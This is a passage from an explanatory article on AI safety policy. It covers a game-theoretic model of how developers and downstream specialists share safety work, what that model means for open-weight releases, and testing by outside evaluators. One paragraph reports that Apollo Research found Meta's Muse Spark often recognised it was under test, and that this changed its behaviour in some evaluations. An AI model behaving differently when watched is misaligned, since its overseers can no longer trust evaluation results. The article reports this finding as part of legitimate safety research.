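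In this example, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, because it requires more than the companies would have done without a rule. But a strict rule for the specialist alone leaves it with no profit, while rules for both companies make both better off than they would be with no rule.

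A safety rule that binds both companies can benefit both, because without one neither can trust the other to do more safety work. They would earn more if each promised extra work and kept the promise, but the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the gain from a binding rule may explain why some companies ask governments to regulate them.

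The companies can prevent some of the damage by changing how they split revenue. With a minimum of 0.40, the split that maximises their combined payoff gives the developer about 40%. At that share the developer has no reason to stop contributing, and safety stays at 0.50. A minimum of 0.49 still lowers safety, even when the companies choose the split this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split in which both companies get something, some weak rule for the specialist will reduce safety.

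They also studied a version in which companies choose performance as well as safety. In an example with one developer and three specialists, a rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a rule for the developer avoided this.

#### What the theory implies for open models

The theory fairly well fits a developer that charges hosts a royalty, as Moonshot does, because the developer gets part of the revenue from other companies' products and can leave some safety work to them. Z.ai's security review makes large hosts meet a standard that Z.ai sets, so it resembles a private version of a rule that applies only to the host.

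A developer that releases a model under the MIT licence gets no share of those companies' revenue. Without any rule, the formulas give

**final safety = r × (δ / 2c₀ + (1 − δ) / 2c₁)**

so a developer with δ = 0 contributes nothing. No rule for the specialist can reduce that contribution further. Whether the product is less safe than it would have been with a closed model depends on who can do the work more cheaply. If both companies have the same costs, the specialist makes up the whole difference and safety stays at 0.50. If the developer can do it at half the cost, an equal split gives 0.75 and free release gives 0.50.

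The developer can often reduce risks at lower cost than specialists can. For example, it can remove dangerous material from the training data once, whereas specialists can't remove it after training. Specialists are better placed to reduce other risks, such as medical errors, which a medical software company understands better than DeepSeek does.

OpenAI and Meta contributed to the safety of their open models, so developers have motives that the theory leaves out. The theory also leaves out the people most likely to cause serious harm. In the theory, specialists can only add safety, and customers pay for it. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will remove safeguards and ignore any rule for specialists, however strict. The theory is therefore more useful for ordinary product failures than for deliberate misuse, where the only duty that can have an effect is one imposed on the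 developer before release.

For ordinary failures, exempting developers can therefore do harm even if a company later in the supply chain has to meet a standard. The EU's exemption doesn't quite fit this case, because it lifts documentation duties and doesn't set a safety level. A broader exemption from testing, combined with modest duties for the companies that build products, would be a much closer match.

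### Safety work by outsiders

Open release also lets other people do safety work that the developer hasn't done. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and publish unflattering results without Z.ai's permission. Dombrowski and colleagues could compare models with and without safeguards, and they released their tools so that others could repeat the measurements. Outsiders can test closed models through an API, but they depend on the developer for deeper testing. When CAISI tested the capabilities of American models, it used versions with the developers' filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

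Developers of closed models do commission outside tests. Meta had Muse Spark tested by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Apollo found that the model recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had tested before. Meta investigated and found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta chose to invite Apollo and publish the finding, whereas Z.ai had no say in CAISI's evaluation of its model.

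Free testing by outsiders could replace some of a developer's own, because a developer that expects CAISI and SaferAI to test its next model saves money by letting them find the problems. This does the public little harm if the model is closed, since the developer can correct it on its own machines. If the model is open, the results usually arrive after people have downloaded it, and the correction reaches only those who install a new version. British and American testers evaluated K3 early enough for the results to matter, but they couldn't make Moonshot delay the release.

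Outsiders' findings are still useful for defence because governments and security teams can learn from them what attackers will soon be able to do for free. They can learn this earlier from closed models, but that lead time is shrinking. UK AISI estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. By June 2026 the gap was down to 4 to 7 months.
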